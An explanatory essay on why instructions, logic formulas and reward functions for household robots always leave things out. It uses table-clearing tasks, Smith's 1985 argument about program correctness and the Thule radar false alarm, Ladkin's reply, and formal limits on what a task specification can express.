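# The limits of describing the physical world to a robot in words or code

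## What does a robot receive when it is given an instruction?

A robot is a computer-controlled machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or other things. It receives instructions as symbols, such as a spoken sentence, code, a logical formula, or a numerical score to increase. It then acts in a world containing things not mentioned in the instructions, such as the wine still in a glass or the child asleep in the next room. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that every description, however long, leaves something out. Others answer that a description only needs to be good enough for its purpose.

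The difficulty is easiest to see in a home, where people give instructions in ordinary words, such as "clear the table", and nobody has arranged the furniture for a robot.

### From the sentence to the motors

Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, describe a robot that does this job on real tables. Two neural networks run it. The first is a vision-language model, a network that has learned from pictures and text together. It takes the camera images and the person's sentence and puts out a short command such as "pick up the cup". The second is a vision-language-action model, a trained network that turns camera images and a sentence into robot movements. It takes the short command, the images and the current positions of the joints and gripper, and puts out the next few movements. In symbols:

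$$\hat{\ell}_t \sim p^{\mathrm{hi}}(\hat{\ell}_t \mid I_t, \ell_t), \qquad A_t \sim p^{\mathrm{lo}}(A_t \mid I_t, \hat{\ell}_t, q_t)$$

Here $\ell_t$ stands for the person's words at time $t$, $I_t$ for the images, $\hat{\ell}_t$ for the short command, $q_t$ for the joint and gripper positions and $A_t$ for the movements. The first network runs again every second, or at once if the person speaks. The second expression does not contain $\ell_t$, so the part of the system that moves the arm never gets the words "clear the table", only the short command that the first network produced from them.

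Other systems put explicit symbols between the instruction and the motion. In *TGPO* (2026), the robot's software holds a graph of the house: its rooms, furniture and objects, the relations between them ("in", "on"), and attributes such as open or closed, clean or dirty. A model turns the instruction and the graph into a series of subgoals, and a symbolic planner searches for actions that lead from the current state to the desired one. The robot must still turn each action into motion. The assistive robot in *StretchBot* (2026) shows the usual steps on a small scale. Given a symbolic command to point at an object, its software computes a target position, finds a path for the joints that avoids collisions, smooths the path and runs it. When the arm arrives within a set tolerance, the reasoning module receives a message that execution has finished.

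That message is enough for pointing but not for clearing a table, because an arm can reach the right place with an empty gripper. Most recent designs therefore have the robot look again after it acts. The model in *Robix* (2025) is allowed to issue only one action at a time ("put the ... into the ...") and receives new camera views before it issues the next. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls the parts of this loop a planner, an executor and a verifier, which checks what happened.

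### States, symbols and wishes

The *state* is the full physical condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including where every cup stands, how warm the soup is, and how much sauce has run under the plate. A robot has symbols and sensor readings that depend on the state, but it never has the state itself.

A *predicate* is a symbol that is true or false of a state, such as "the cup is full". *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that the true predicates are the facts of that state, and that actions change which predicates are true. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses predicates such as `ontop`, `inside`, `cooked` and `stained` to define 100 household chores for simulated robots. An instruction's *vocabulary* is the set of predicates and quantities available for writing it. If the vocabulary has no word for "chipped", the writer cannot ask for plates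 without chips.

*Grounding* is the link between a symbol and the things or sensor readings it stands for. In a simulator the link is direct. To decide whether an apple is cooked, the program of Srivastava and colleagues looks up the apple's thermal record. But someone still has to choose the threshold at which a description becomes true. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), the successor to that collection, reports that under the older definitions a window counted as open as soon as it was slightly ajar, and the chore then counted as done, although few people would call such a window open. The designers addressed this by using a predicate with three values.

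A robot in a real kitchen has no record to look up. *Semiotic Schemas* (Roy, 2005) sets two conditions for a grounded belief that a particular cup is on the table. The cup itself must have caused the belief, through light or touch, and the belief must support predictions about what will happen to the cup if the robot acts. Roy argues that being told about the cup is not enough, because a human's description will very probably not quite match the actual room, and a robot that cannot check it will fail. How symbols get links to physical things is a general puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had earlier named the symbol grounding problem.

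Two further terms concern people's wishes. The *requirement* is what people want to be true in the world. After dinner that might be a table free for homework, with the leftovers still fit to eat tomorrow. The *specification* is the statement, in words, logic or code, of what the machine itself must do. Srivastava and colleagues treat a chore as two sets of states, the possible starting states and the acceptable final ones, and this gives a handy way to picture the difference. Let $R$ be the set of final states that the family would accept and $S$ the set that satisfies the specification. A *specification gap* is any difference between them. States in $S$ but not in $R$ are results that pass the test and annoy the family; states in $R$ but not in $S$ would have pleased everyone, and the test rejects them. (The picture is too simple in one respect, since people also care how the robot got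 there.)

Neither set is easy to write down. Srivastava and colleagues had freelance workers with no training in logic write the definitions. Each chore got two, because a chore can differ by time, place or person. The public catalogue has since grown, and it includes several entries on clearing tables that do not agree with one another.

The goal of BEHAVIOR's *clearing_the_table_after_dinner-0* is to have every cup, every bowl and the ketchup bottle inside a bucket. The almost identically named *clearing_table_after_dinner-0* starts with chicken and spinach on a plate. The food must go into a plastic container, and the plate into the sink or next to it. All the containers must go into the refrigerator, including a second one that may well be empty. *clearing_table_after_supper-0* also requires the leftovers to go into the refrigerator, and the plates and forks into the dishwasher. *clearing_table_after_coffee-0*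 has no table, only a kitchen counter with two mugs. Both mugs must end up in the dishwasher and neither may be full of coffee, but the goal doesn't specify where the coffee should go, so a robot could meet it by pouring the coffee on the floor.

Each of these four goals makes sense for somebody's evening, and the writers had no reason to cover anyone else's. But none of them requires the table to be empty. A robot could satisfy the first by lifting a bucket onto the table and filling it there.

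A specification also depends on claims about how the world behaves, called *environment assumptions*. "Put everything from the table into the dishwasher" meets the family's requirement only if everything on the table is a dish and everyone has finished eating. When an assumption is false, the robot can follow the specification exactly and still fail to meet the requirement.

### The same command in four forms

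The first form of instruction is a sentence, such as "clear the table". It is short because the speaker relies on the listener to know what tables are for.

A program spells out steps:

```
for thing in objects_on(table):
    pick_up(thing)
    place_in(thing, tray)
```

The sentence didn't specify which objects to move or where to put them. Here the programmer has decided that everything, including the vase, goes on the tray. The code doesn't show the grounding, which happens inside `objects_on`, where some detector has to turn camera images into the list of objects.

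Engineers can also write the command in temporal logic, which *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) describes as a language of formulas that put constraints on sequences of events over time. With $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", the command becomes

$$\mathbf{F}\;\forall x\; \neg\,\mathrm{On}(x, \mathrm{table})$$

or: at some moment nothing is on the table. One such moment suffices. A robot that takes everything off and then puts it all back has satisfied the formula, and an engineer who minds that must write $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}$, "eventually always". Nothing in either version concerns where the dishes go or whether they survive.

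The fourth form is an *objective*, or reward function, which is a numerical score that the robot is built or trained to maximize. If $n(s)$ is the number of objects on the table in state $s$, a simple choice is $r(s) = -n(s)$, added up over time, so that the robot scores higher the sooner the table is bare. A *side effect* is a change the robot makes that the objective does not include, such as spilling gravy on the carpet, and it does not lower the score.

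Formulas and objectives are close relatives. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) sets out what it takes to turn one into the other, chiefly a way to measure how nearly a formula is satisfied instead of a bare yes or no. For "eventually the table is empty" the standard construction gives

$$\rho = \max_t \bigl(1 - n(s_t)\bigr)$$

which is 1 if the table was bare at some moment, 0 if the robot never got below one object, and −4 if it never got below five. Training can then push $\rho$ upward. Whatever the formula left out, $\rho$ leaves out as well.

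Beyond these four, *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) lists contracts between subsystems, partially ordered rules and notations from the study of human dance. It is more useful to divide instructions into goal-based and action-based, as *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does, than to divide them by notation. The survey's example is "avoid the red room". As a goal, it is a formula, "not in the red room", which holds in any building. As actions, it might be "north, north, west, west, north, north", which works in one building but may lead into the red room in another. A goal leaves the robot free to choose the means, for better or worse, while a list of actions removes that freedom and most of the robot's ability to adapt.

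People can try to make an instruction less vague by translating it into a formal language. Cohen and colleagues point out that many formal languages are general enough to be translated into one another, with some added length, but that no known formal language can capture all of English. They also report that when language models translate household goals into formal ones, the models fill in details that the speaker left out. This is convenient, but it means that part of the resulting specification comes from the model rather than the person.

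### Omission, misattachment and lack of skill

When a robot puts the wrong thing in the bin, the fault may lie in the instruction, in the grounding (how the robot matched the words to objects), or in the movement of its hand. These faults are easy to confuse, and they need different fixes.

An instruction can omit something that matters. In *Action Contextualization* (2024), a table holds a whole apple, a half-eaten apple, a full champagne glass, an empty one and some paper balls, with a trash can and a sink nearby. "Clear the table" does not specify whether the full glass should go in the sink or be left for a guest who has stepped outside. Robots do not stop at such gaps, and often they guess. The instruction in *Growing from Exploration* (2024) was fairly careful: put rubbish in the bin and useful objects on the shelf. The table held a basket, a remote control, a water bottle, a white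 paper and a box. The language model's log contains the remark that papers can usually count as rubbish. That is usually true, but occasionally the paper is something a person needs, such as a tax form.

Designers who do not want the robot to guess what an instruction leaves out also give it standing rules. The household prompt in *CATWAY* (2026) forbids the robot to carry out any instruction that would foreseeably create an injury hazard for a person or animal or damage the home. The robot in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) loads a set of cleaning rules once the user has left the desk. It then throws out an empty juice bottle but leaves alone the laptop, which no user would think to mention.

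In other cases the instruction is complete, but the robot attaches a symbol to the wrong thing. When Shi and colleagues replaced their own first network with the general-purpose model GPT-4o, it sometimes labelled everything on the table "plate" or "spoon". An explicit order to remove only the plates would not have helped. Omission and bad grounding often occur together, as with the tax form. The practical test is whether a better instruction would have prevented the mistake. The instruction was at fault if the owner never explained which papers matter, but the grounding was at fault if the owner said "keep anything with writing on it" and the camera missed the writing.

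Finally, the robot may lack the skill. Shi and colleagues checked for this by having a human expert type the short commands in place of the first network. The second network then carried them out almost without fault, so most failures had come from choosing the command, and few from moving the arm. That result holds for jobs the robot had trained on. Mao and colleagues tested a much wider range of household tasks in 50 simulated layouts, and there physical execution was the weaker part. One agent, built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, touched the right object in 80% of trials that required it to work out the target from a user's preferences or a sorting rule, but scored only 29.2 out of 100 for progress on physical tasks with explicit instructions. The best system on those tasks scored 42.5. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since touching an object is much easier than completing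 a chore, but because the instructions for the physical tasks were explicit, omissions by the user can explain little of the shortfall. In 2026, lack of skill is probably still the most common reason a robot fails to clear a table.

This is also the failure that researchers can most easily see. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) counts a task as solved if the final scene satisfies a success predicate, and robot tests generally work this way. Dropping a cup lowers the score, and mistaking a plate for a spoon usually does too. But somebody also has to write the success predicate, and if that person forgets the same thing as the person who wrote the instruction, the robot gets a full score. Better hands do not fix this, and they let the robot carry out a faulty instruction more thoroughly. The remaining questions are whether people can remove the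 omissions, by writing more or by letting the machine learn the rest, and, if they cannot, how a machine should act on instructions that are bound to be incomplete.

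## Is every description of the world partial, and does it matter?

To leave nothing out of an instruction, people would have to describe the world completely. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that they cannot. He was discussing computers that warn of missile attacks, but his argument applies to any machine that computes with symbols and then acts physically, including robots.

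Smith argued that people could not sleep more easily even if somebody proved that all the programs controlling nuclear weapons were correct. Such proofs belong to *program verification*, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to show that a program meets its specification.

### Partial models and whole actions

Smith argues that anyone who designs a computer system starts from a model, a way of conceiving of the world in limited terms. A program that gives a patient a drug might treat the rate of absorption as proportional to body weight. The programmer writes this model into the machine as rules and data, which the machine then works from. Some traffic lights rely on detectors under the street that respond to metal. They work on a model in which vehicles contain plenty of metal, so cyclists have trouble getting a green light. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across an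 intersection when the cross-traffic got a green light, because the lights were timed for faster vehicles.

A model has to leave things out. The drug program uses the patient's weight and ignores the patient's taste in music, and a program that tried to take in everything would never work out the dose. Smith thinks human thought has to leave things out too. When we put two things in one category, we ignore the differences between them, and a person who couldn't ignore anything would be unable to act.

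People write instructions in a limited vocabulary, but a robot's movements change the physical world, including things the instructions leave out. A robot that lifts "the cup" also lifts the tea in it and the corner of the napkin stuck underneath.

The last step concerns the fit between the model and the world. Model theory, a branch of logic, doesn't cover this fit, because it relates descriptions to models that are themselves mathematical structures. Smith draws the model between the computer and the world. Mathematics covers the relation between computer and model, but he writes that there is no theory of the relation between model and world "at this point in intellectual history". He therefore concludes that a proof about a program cannot assure anyone that the program will do what people intend.

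### The moon over Thule

Smith's main example comes from Thule in Greenland, where the United States had built a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. On 5 October 1960 the station reported a large attack. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected off the rising moon.

The station was almost new, having started operating on 30 September according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. (*Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, by the radar engineers Stone and Banner, dates the alarm to 6 September, which would put it before the station opened, so the October date is more likely.) The signals took 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and come back, but Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains that they looked on the screens exactly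 like echoes from much nearer missiles. A pulse radar normally works out distance from the time since its latest pulse, so a late echo of an earlier pulse can look like a nearby object. The system thus depended on an environment assumption that nobody had checked, namely that nothing far beyond missile range would send back a strong echo.

Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some accounts of the next few minutes describe calm checking and others something close to panic. In Smith's version, officers at a hastily convened conference noted that international tension was low and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Wainstein and colleagues add that the system had predicted no points of impact, and that the military commands treated the alarm as false. Stone and Banner credit a captain at the station, who switched off the transmitter in the sector that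 was producing the alarms and saw the echoes stop. Echoes from missiles would have stopped too, so he presumably had some further clue, perhaps the delay. In all these versions, people used knowledge that the warning program did not contain.

A team from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that had helped design the system, proposed a simple repair: changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. By the time an echo returns from the moon, the radar has moved to another frequency and no longer picks it up, whereas an echo from a missile 4,800 kilometres away returns in about 0.03 seconds. The moon caused no more false alarms. Adding one distinction was enough, without a complete description of the sky. But Wright stresses that nobody had considered the problem during the design, and that it came to light only when the system was in use. A proof would probably not have exposed it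 earlier, because the same people who overlooked the moon would have written the formal specification.

Smith blames another false alarm on an operator who mounted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects this story. On 9 November 1979, test software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the regular warning display in a way that engineers could never reproduce. Officials dropped the alarm after learning that other warning systems had reported no launches, a check that a proof about the display's software could not have provided.

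### What a correctness proof compares

In Smith's milk delivery example, the specification is to deliver once to each store over the shortest total distance, while the program begins with instructions to go four blocks north and turn right. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

Suppose a specification requires a program to take a number $C$ and produce numbers $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. A programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until one works, and proves that it meets this specification. She gives it 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is correct, but she forgot to write down that she wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself. She adds that neither $A$ nor $B$ may equal 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

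In Smith's view, the proof established that two formal descriptions of much the same kind, the specification and the program, agree with each other. He wants computer scientists to call this *relative consistency* instead of "correctness", a word he considers somewhere between misleading and immoral. If the two descriptions disagree, the mathematics gives no reason to prefer the specification over the program. In practice, people adjust both until they match.

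The sets $R$ (final states that people would accept) and $S$ (those that satisfy the specification) make the point more exact. Let $B$ now stand for the final states that the program can bring about if the model is right, and $W$ for those it can bring about in the real world. People want $W$ to lie inside $R$, and one way to be sure of that is

$$W \subseteq B \subseteq S \subseteq R$$

A correctness proof establishes the middle link, $B \subseteq S$. The factoring program broke the link on the right, because the answer 1 and 14 lies in $S$ but not in $R$. The Thule radar broke the link on the left, because the real sky produced a result for which the model had no place. (A program can also do well without the whole chain. A factoring program that happened to try 2 before 1 would return 2 and 7 under the careless specification.)

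Testing a robot's program in a simulator does not show that the model matches the world. Engineers build the simulator from a model, so the test only checks the program against that model. BEHAVIOR, for example, tests robots on simulated household chores, and a robot with a perfect score there could still fail in a real kitchen where the drawers stick.

Smith uses a refrigerator to show how hard it is to secure the link between a model and the world. A company orders refrigerators from an outside supplier and wants a contract so precise that anything that fulfils it will be acceptable. The contract requires an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts of power, a manufacturing cost below $100 and half a cubic metre of space. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or one that shoots out projectiles when somebody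 opens the door.

The contract can also reject good refrigerators. A customer might put a running toaster inside, or unplug the machine, and then complain that the temperature is too high. To exclude such cases, the contract would have to describe proper use, and therefore the refrigerator's surroundings as well as the refrigerator. Smith concludes from examples that it is generally impossible to include everything one wants, though he does not prove that the list of conditions is endless. Companies still buy refrigerators under contract and mostly get what they ordered. Smith attributes this to common sense, which people use to fill in what the contract leaves out.

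### When does an omission matter?

A description can be partial and still be good enough. A thermostat can keep most homes warm using only the temperature near one wall. Smith accepts the general point, writing that every model fails to match the world in indefinitely many ways. He attributes the failure at Thule to a mismatch that was "crucial and relevant".

The argument that a partial description is inadequate needs more premises. The description must omit something that affects whether people would accept the outcome and that varies across the places where the machine works. A robot's instructions can safely omit the direction of gravity because it is the same in every kitchen on Earth. The machine must also lack the background understanding to notice the omission, since otherwise it could do what the refrigerator supplier does. Even then, a person may step in and prevent harm. At Thule,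 the omitted moon mattered and the computers could not recognize it, but the officers had time to think. Smith feared planned weapons that would decide within seconds.

Whether a machine lacks background understanding is a more open question than it was in 1985, when Smith wrote flatly that computer programs had no common sense. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anyone could supply common sense as a list of facts. The language models that now direct household robots supply some, but only as default assumptions, such as that papers are rubbish.

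The reason something is missing also matters. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) distinguish abstraction, where an engineer deliberately leaves out unneeded detail, from a failure to represent the system faithfully, where the specification lacks knowledge that its purpose requires. A rough specification is useful for exploring a design because it takes little effort to write and soon reveals ambiguities, but the same gaps can give wrong results when engineers want to prove something. In one example they mention, a check of an infusion pump, which feeds fluid or drugs into a patient, reported a problem that did not exist, and the engineers had to make the specification much more complex to eliminate the false report.

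Their other example is a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Engineers give this specification to a synthesis program, which tries to construct a controller that satisfies it whatever the surroundings do. The program reports that no such controller exists, because the specification doesn't rule out walls moving and hitting the robot. The engineers have to add the assumption that walls stay where they are, which a human worker wouldn't need to be told, before the program can look for a controller again.

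This failure is the reverse of the one at Thule. The synthesis program allowed for everything that the specification did not exclude, so the omission led to a refusal. The radar's program had no category for the moon and put the echoes into the nearest one, so the omission led to an alarm. The effect of an omission therefore depends partly on how the machine treats whatever its description leaves open. A household robot that worked like the synthesis program would never start, because its specification doesn't exclude a collapsing table, while one that worked like the radar's program would clear away the tax form.

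It can be hard to tell whether a description omits a detail deliberately or because the writer didn't know or think of it. Someone who reads "put the plates in the dishwasher" can't tell whether the writer decided the hand-painted plate would survive or forgot that the family owned one. Engineers can help by recording what they left out on purpose, but that record won't include details that never occurred to them.

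### Ladkin's reply

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, disputes both the argument and its conclusion. As a computer scientist interested in accidents involving computer-controlled aircraft, he accepts that systems fail, but he objects to Smith's claim that abstraction always does some violence to its subject. If he tells someone that his jacket is red, he leaves out its size and pockets, but the statement is still true.

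Ladkin thinks the word "model" hides the difference between a facsimile and a description. A one-tenth scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is a facsimile, with a length and a material that differ from those of the real aircraft. A description has no wrong values for the properties it omits, because it gives them no values. If a basket is described as containing five eggs, and it does, somebody who reasons about that number is reasoning about the basket. Some approximations also become exact within limits. He writes that Euclid's geometry describes the world exactly for surfaces of a square metre and arithmetic to three significant digits, although physicists have shown that space is not quite Euclidean.

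Ladkin seems right about this, and it matters for the optimistic side. If every description distorted the world, nobody could check whether a given distortion was harmless, because the check would rely on other distorted descriptions. If descriptions can be true as far as they go, people can ask whether each omission is relevant. But a true description can still omit something the robot needs to know. "The plate is on the table" is true of a plate with a cracked rim, and a robot relying on that sentence may still lift the plate by the crack.

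Ladkin's other main argument borrows from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. John Locke had held, on the usual reading, that people perceive only ideas in their minds, caused by objects. Berkeley replied that nobody could then know whether the ideas resembled the objects. Ladkin applies this to models. If designers could reach the world only through a facsimile, they couldn't compare the two, and nothing would make it a facsimile of an aircraft rather than of anything else. So designers must have some direct access to the world, and can therefore sometimes describe it in the specification without a facsimile in between.

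This counts against a stronger claim than the one Smith makes. Smith says that nobody has a theory of how models fit the world, but people could still compare a model with the world by looking. He describes an industrial robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt and learns from its cameras or force sensors whether its model of the wheel was accurate. Ladkin recognizes that Smith's wording is weaker, but argues that Smith needs the stronger claim to rule out proof in every case. This criticism is fair, since Smith sometimes writes as though no system could escape the problem. But Smith's warning about missile-warning computers depends only on the weaker claim.

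Ladkin then gives cases that avoid this problem. For some mathematical tasks, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, the requirement is itself mathematical, and people can establish that it is right. Smith had already allowed this exception for mathematics. To account for broken hardware, Ladkin rewrites the requirement that a system satisfy a condition $P$ as "either the hardware has failed or $P$". (The philosopher James Fetzer had raised a separate dispute over whether proofs can apply to physical machines at all.) For systems with human operators, the specification can state what the system will do *if* the operators do their part.

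A robot's designers could write an environment assumption into the specification in the same way: if everything on the table is a dish, the robot will clear the table and break nothing. Stating the assumption shows the designers where to look after a failure, but it doesn't stop the robot from breaking a vase left on the table.

Ladkin has no such device for the requirement itself. He calls requirements the logical weak point and agrees with Smith that it is often impossible to establish precisely that a system does what its users intend. He adds that this is true of bridges as well as computers, though harder to deal with in computers. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later reached a similar position. In a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two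 formal models are consistent with each other. The software engineer Michael Jackson also based his account of requirements on the separation between a machine and the world it is meant to affect. Smith and Ladkin disagree about whether any system can be proved correct, but they agree that no proof can confirm that somebody has properly written down the requirement for a system that clears tables, because that requirement is about plates and people.

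### Reliable people and orderly places

Smith says that people work from partial models too. He asks his audience to imagine a soldier leaving for war, told to obey his commander, help his fellow soldiers and honour his country. Nobody expects these words to cover every situation. A soldier who follows orders blindly and murders civilians can face a court-martial, because people expect him to notice when an instruction no longer fits. Smith observes that people call one another reliable, and reserve "correct" for particular actions in particular circumstances.

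Organizations also come to trust a program mostly through experience, once it has worked well enough for long enough where they use it. A proof at best adds some assurance. This approach requires room for failure along the way, which was a serious problem for the missile defences that the United States was planning in 1985, because nobody could test them in a real nuclear war. It is a smaller problem for a household robot, which can break a plate and do better the next day, so Smith's remedy suits robots better than the weapons he was worried about.

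However, he writes that a machine learns from acting only if it can sense the result, assess it, revise its model and recover from small mistakes. A robot can sense that its gripper has closed on air, but it gets no signal that throwing away a tax form was a mistake, because the form drops into the bin just as rubbish would. The owner may not notice until it is time to file taxes.

Smith also makes an exception for orderly settings, which he calls "systematic domains", a term from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In these, the relevant objects, properties and relations are clear and regular in advance. His examples are warehouse inventories, blood infections and the flight paths of aircraft near an airport, which he contrasts with teaching and negotiation. He notes that telephone companies can model lines and connections very well, but not what callers say to each other. Orderliness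 is a matter of degree, and even at airports people work alongside the computers because unforeseen things happen. The warehouse with its possibly moving walls is an orderly setting of this kind. The engineers had to add an assumption, but it took only one sentence and was true. A dining room after a family dinner is much less orderly, so describing it would take many such assumptions, and some would be false within days.

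### Reckoning, judgment and the counting of objects

In his 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith calls what the good soldier has *judgment*. The University of Toronto, where he taught, summarizes his definition as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He contrasts it with *reckoning*, the calculation at which computers excel. A review in Philosophy Now compares judgment to the ancient Greek idea of practical wisdom and describes it as the ability to act well in uncertain, underdefined surroundings. In 1985 Smith had said only that nobody knew what human responsibility consisted of. In 2019 he proposed a condition, that a system must care about the difference between how things are and how it represents them. He held that no approach to artificial intelligence at the time, including learning systems, had begun to deal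 with this.

In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute from the year after Smith's death, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says this is still true. She argues that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. She may be right, but that doesn't settle how well a robot can clear a table. The owner wants a robot that stops and asks about the paper with the official stamp. If it does this dependably, she may not mind whether the paper matters to it. Smith would probably answer that only a system that cares will be dependable when something truly new turns up. Mitchell doesn't offer a test that would decide the question, and neither does Smith in the passages she quotes.

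In the book, Smith also argues that dividing the world into separate objects is already an achievement of intelligence. He calls this *registering* the world, and people do it differently for different purposes. The 1985 paper had largely taken the objects for granted, though it said that a model ignores most of their properties.

The objective $r(s) = -n(s)$, which penalizes a robot for each object left on the table, shows why this matters in practice. A plate with three chicken bones on it is one object to someone clearing dishes and four to someone sorting food waste. Spilled gravy might be one object, several, or none. A programmer or a trained network has to determine how to count objects before the robot can maximize the score. Under some ways of counting, $n(s)$ is zero while there is still gravy on the table.

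## When is a vocabulary too poor to state a task?

Counting the objects on a table can't distinguish a clean table from one with gravy on it, so a family that cares about the gravy has to add another quantity.

A vocabulary is too poor to state a task exactly if every predicate and quantity in it has the same value for two courses of events, one a success and the other a failure. An instruction written in that vocabulary has to treat the two alike, so it can't allow the success and rule out the failure.

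Every description is partial, as Smith points out, so the cells will always have many members. This does no harm as long as the members of each cell all succeed or all fail. Two evenings that differ only in the colour of the napkins can share a cell if nobody cares about that difference.

### A hundred cups

Suppose 100 cups are left around a house after a party. Forty have lids, 45 are open and empty, and 15 are open and full. A robot should carry to the kitchen every cup that will not spill. Lidded cups never spill and open full ones always do, but the instruction can use only the predicates "open" and "lidded". It can therefore separate the cups into only two groups, which allows four possible rules. If a spill has a penalty of 5 and a cup wrongly left behind has a penalty of 1, the four rules compare as follows.

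| Rule | Spills | Cups wrongly left | Mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move every cup | 15 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| Move only lidded cups | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Move only open cups | 15 | 40 | 55 | 115 |
| Move nothing | 0 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Every rule makes at least 15 mistakes, because the cell of open cups mixes 45 that should move with 15 that should not. If cell $k$ holds $g_k$ cups that should move and $b_k$ that should stay, the smallest possible number of mistakes and the smallest possible cost are

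$$\sum_k \min(g_k, b_k) = 15, \qquad \sum_k \min(g_k, 5b_k) = 45$$

The rule with the fewest mistakes does not have the lowest loss here. Moving the open cups is better than leaving them only if each spill adds less than 3 to the loss. Choosing at random doesn't help either, since moving a fraction $q$ of the open cups gives an average loss of $75q + 45(1-q)$, which is never below 45.

Adding the predicate "full" separates the 45 open cups that should move from the 15 that should stay, and both the mistakes and the penalty fall to zero. A predicate unrelated to tea can also help. If 10 of the full cups and 5 of the open empty ones are blue, a robot that leaves the blue open cups and moves the other open ones makes 10 mistakes, with a total penalty of 30. This improvement lasts only as long as the hosts keep the same cups.

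The predicate "full" can also become insufficient. At the next party, three of the lidded cups might be full and have loose lids. Moving all the lidded cups would then incur a penalty of 15, and leaving them all would incur 37, so the robot's best option would be to move them and spill three. Adding a predicate for loose lids would remove this error, until some other feature mattered. Each yes-or-no predicate can double the number of cases the writer has to consider, so ten predicates can produce 1,024 cases.

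The writer could also forbid the result, tea on the floor. This rules out every spill without needing a predicate for fullness, but it doesn't tell the robot which cups to leave alone. A vocabulary can therefore be rich enough to state a task even if the robot can't find out how to do it.

### The corridor

In *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, the roboticists Başak Sakçak, Dylan Shell and Jason O'Kane make the cell test precise. They start from a complete record of what happens, which they call a trace:

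$$\omega = (x_1, u_1, y_1, x_2, u_2, y_2, \dots)$$

Here the $x_i$ are states, the $u_i$ are the robot's actions and the $y_i$ are its sensor readings. The trace never ends, so that a task can be a standing duty such as returning to a charger again and again. A task $T$ is simply the set of traces that count as success. A *condenser* $c$ is a function that keeps only some of the information in a trace, for instance the states. The task is well-posed under $c$ if

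$$c^{-1}(c(T)) = T$$

To apply the test, we condense every successful trace, which gives the set $c(T)$, and then collect every possible trace that condenses to a member of $c(T)$. If the collection contains a failure, that failure condenses to the same result as some success, so no instruction about the condensed traces can accept one and reject the other.

The paper's main example is a corridor of ten places, numbered from the left. The robot can start in any of them and does not know which. The action R moves it one place to the right and L moves it one place to the left, but if a wall is in the way, it stays where it is.

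If this robot has no sensors and its task is to visit place 1 at some time, the formula $\mathbf{F}\,x_1$ ("eventually at place 1") expresses the task in terms of states, but nothing written in terms of actions and readings can express it. A robot that starts at place 1 and moves right forever has succeeded before it moves, while one that starts at place 2 and does the same never succeeds. Yet their actions are identical, and neither has any readings. Knowing its present position would not help the robot. After nine moves to the right, it can be certain that it is at place 10, wherever it began, but it can't work out whether it began at place 1.

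In the reverse case, a sensor measures the distance to the left-hand wall but sometimes gets the sign wrong, so at place 3 it may report 3 or −3. The task is to get a negative reading at least once, which would be evidence that the sensor is faulty. An engineer can state this task in terms of readings but not in terms of states, because the robot can follow the same path twice and get a negative reading on only one of the trips.

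In the corridor example, states and sensor readings can each express something the other can't. Smith and his critics mostly worried about what a description leaves out of the physical world. But an instruction can also concern what the robot measures or finds out, which a complete account of where everything is would not cover.

A task that fails the test may still have a useful substitute. "Move left nine times" brings the sensorless robot to place 1 from anywhere, and it uses only actions. It is stricter than the task, because a robot that starts at place 2, takes one step left and stops has completed the task without following the instruction. Similarly, a writer who can't distinguish the open cups from one another can ask for only the lidded ones. Both substitutes keep the cells that contain only successes and give up the mixed ones, so every result that satisfies them is acceptable,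 but they exclude some other acceptable results. This works only if at least one cell contains only successes and the robot can reach it.

### What the robot can infer

Besides states and actions with sensor readings, Sakçak and colleagues consider a third basis for instructions, the *information state*, which is the set of states still possible given everything the robot has done and sensed. Many robots act on estimates of this kind, so engineers often want to write instructions about them.

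The symbols can mislead because they look the same as before but are grounded differently. In an instruction about states, $x_1$ is true when the robot is at place 1. In an instruction about information states, it is true when the robot cannot rule out being at place 1. Suppose the sensorless robot is at place 7 and takes one step left. It now cannot rule out any of places 1 to 9, so on the second reading it has already satisfied $\mathbf{F}\,x_1$, even though it is at place 6.

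A task might be expressible in all three ways, in two, or in only one, which gives seven combinations. According to the paper, only four of these can occur.

| States | Actions and readings | Information states | Verdict in the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | possible | keep returning to a goal that a sensor can detect |
| yes | no | no | possible | visit place 1 without sensors |
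| no | yes | no | possible | receive a negative reading |
| no | yes | yes | possible | find out which end of a symmetrical room the robot is in |
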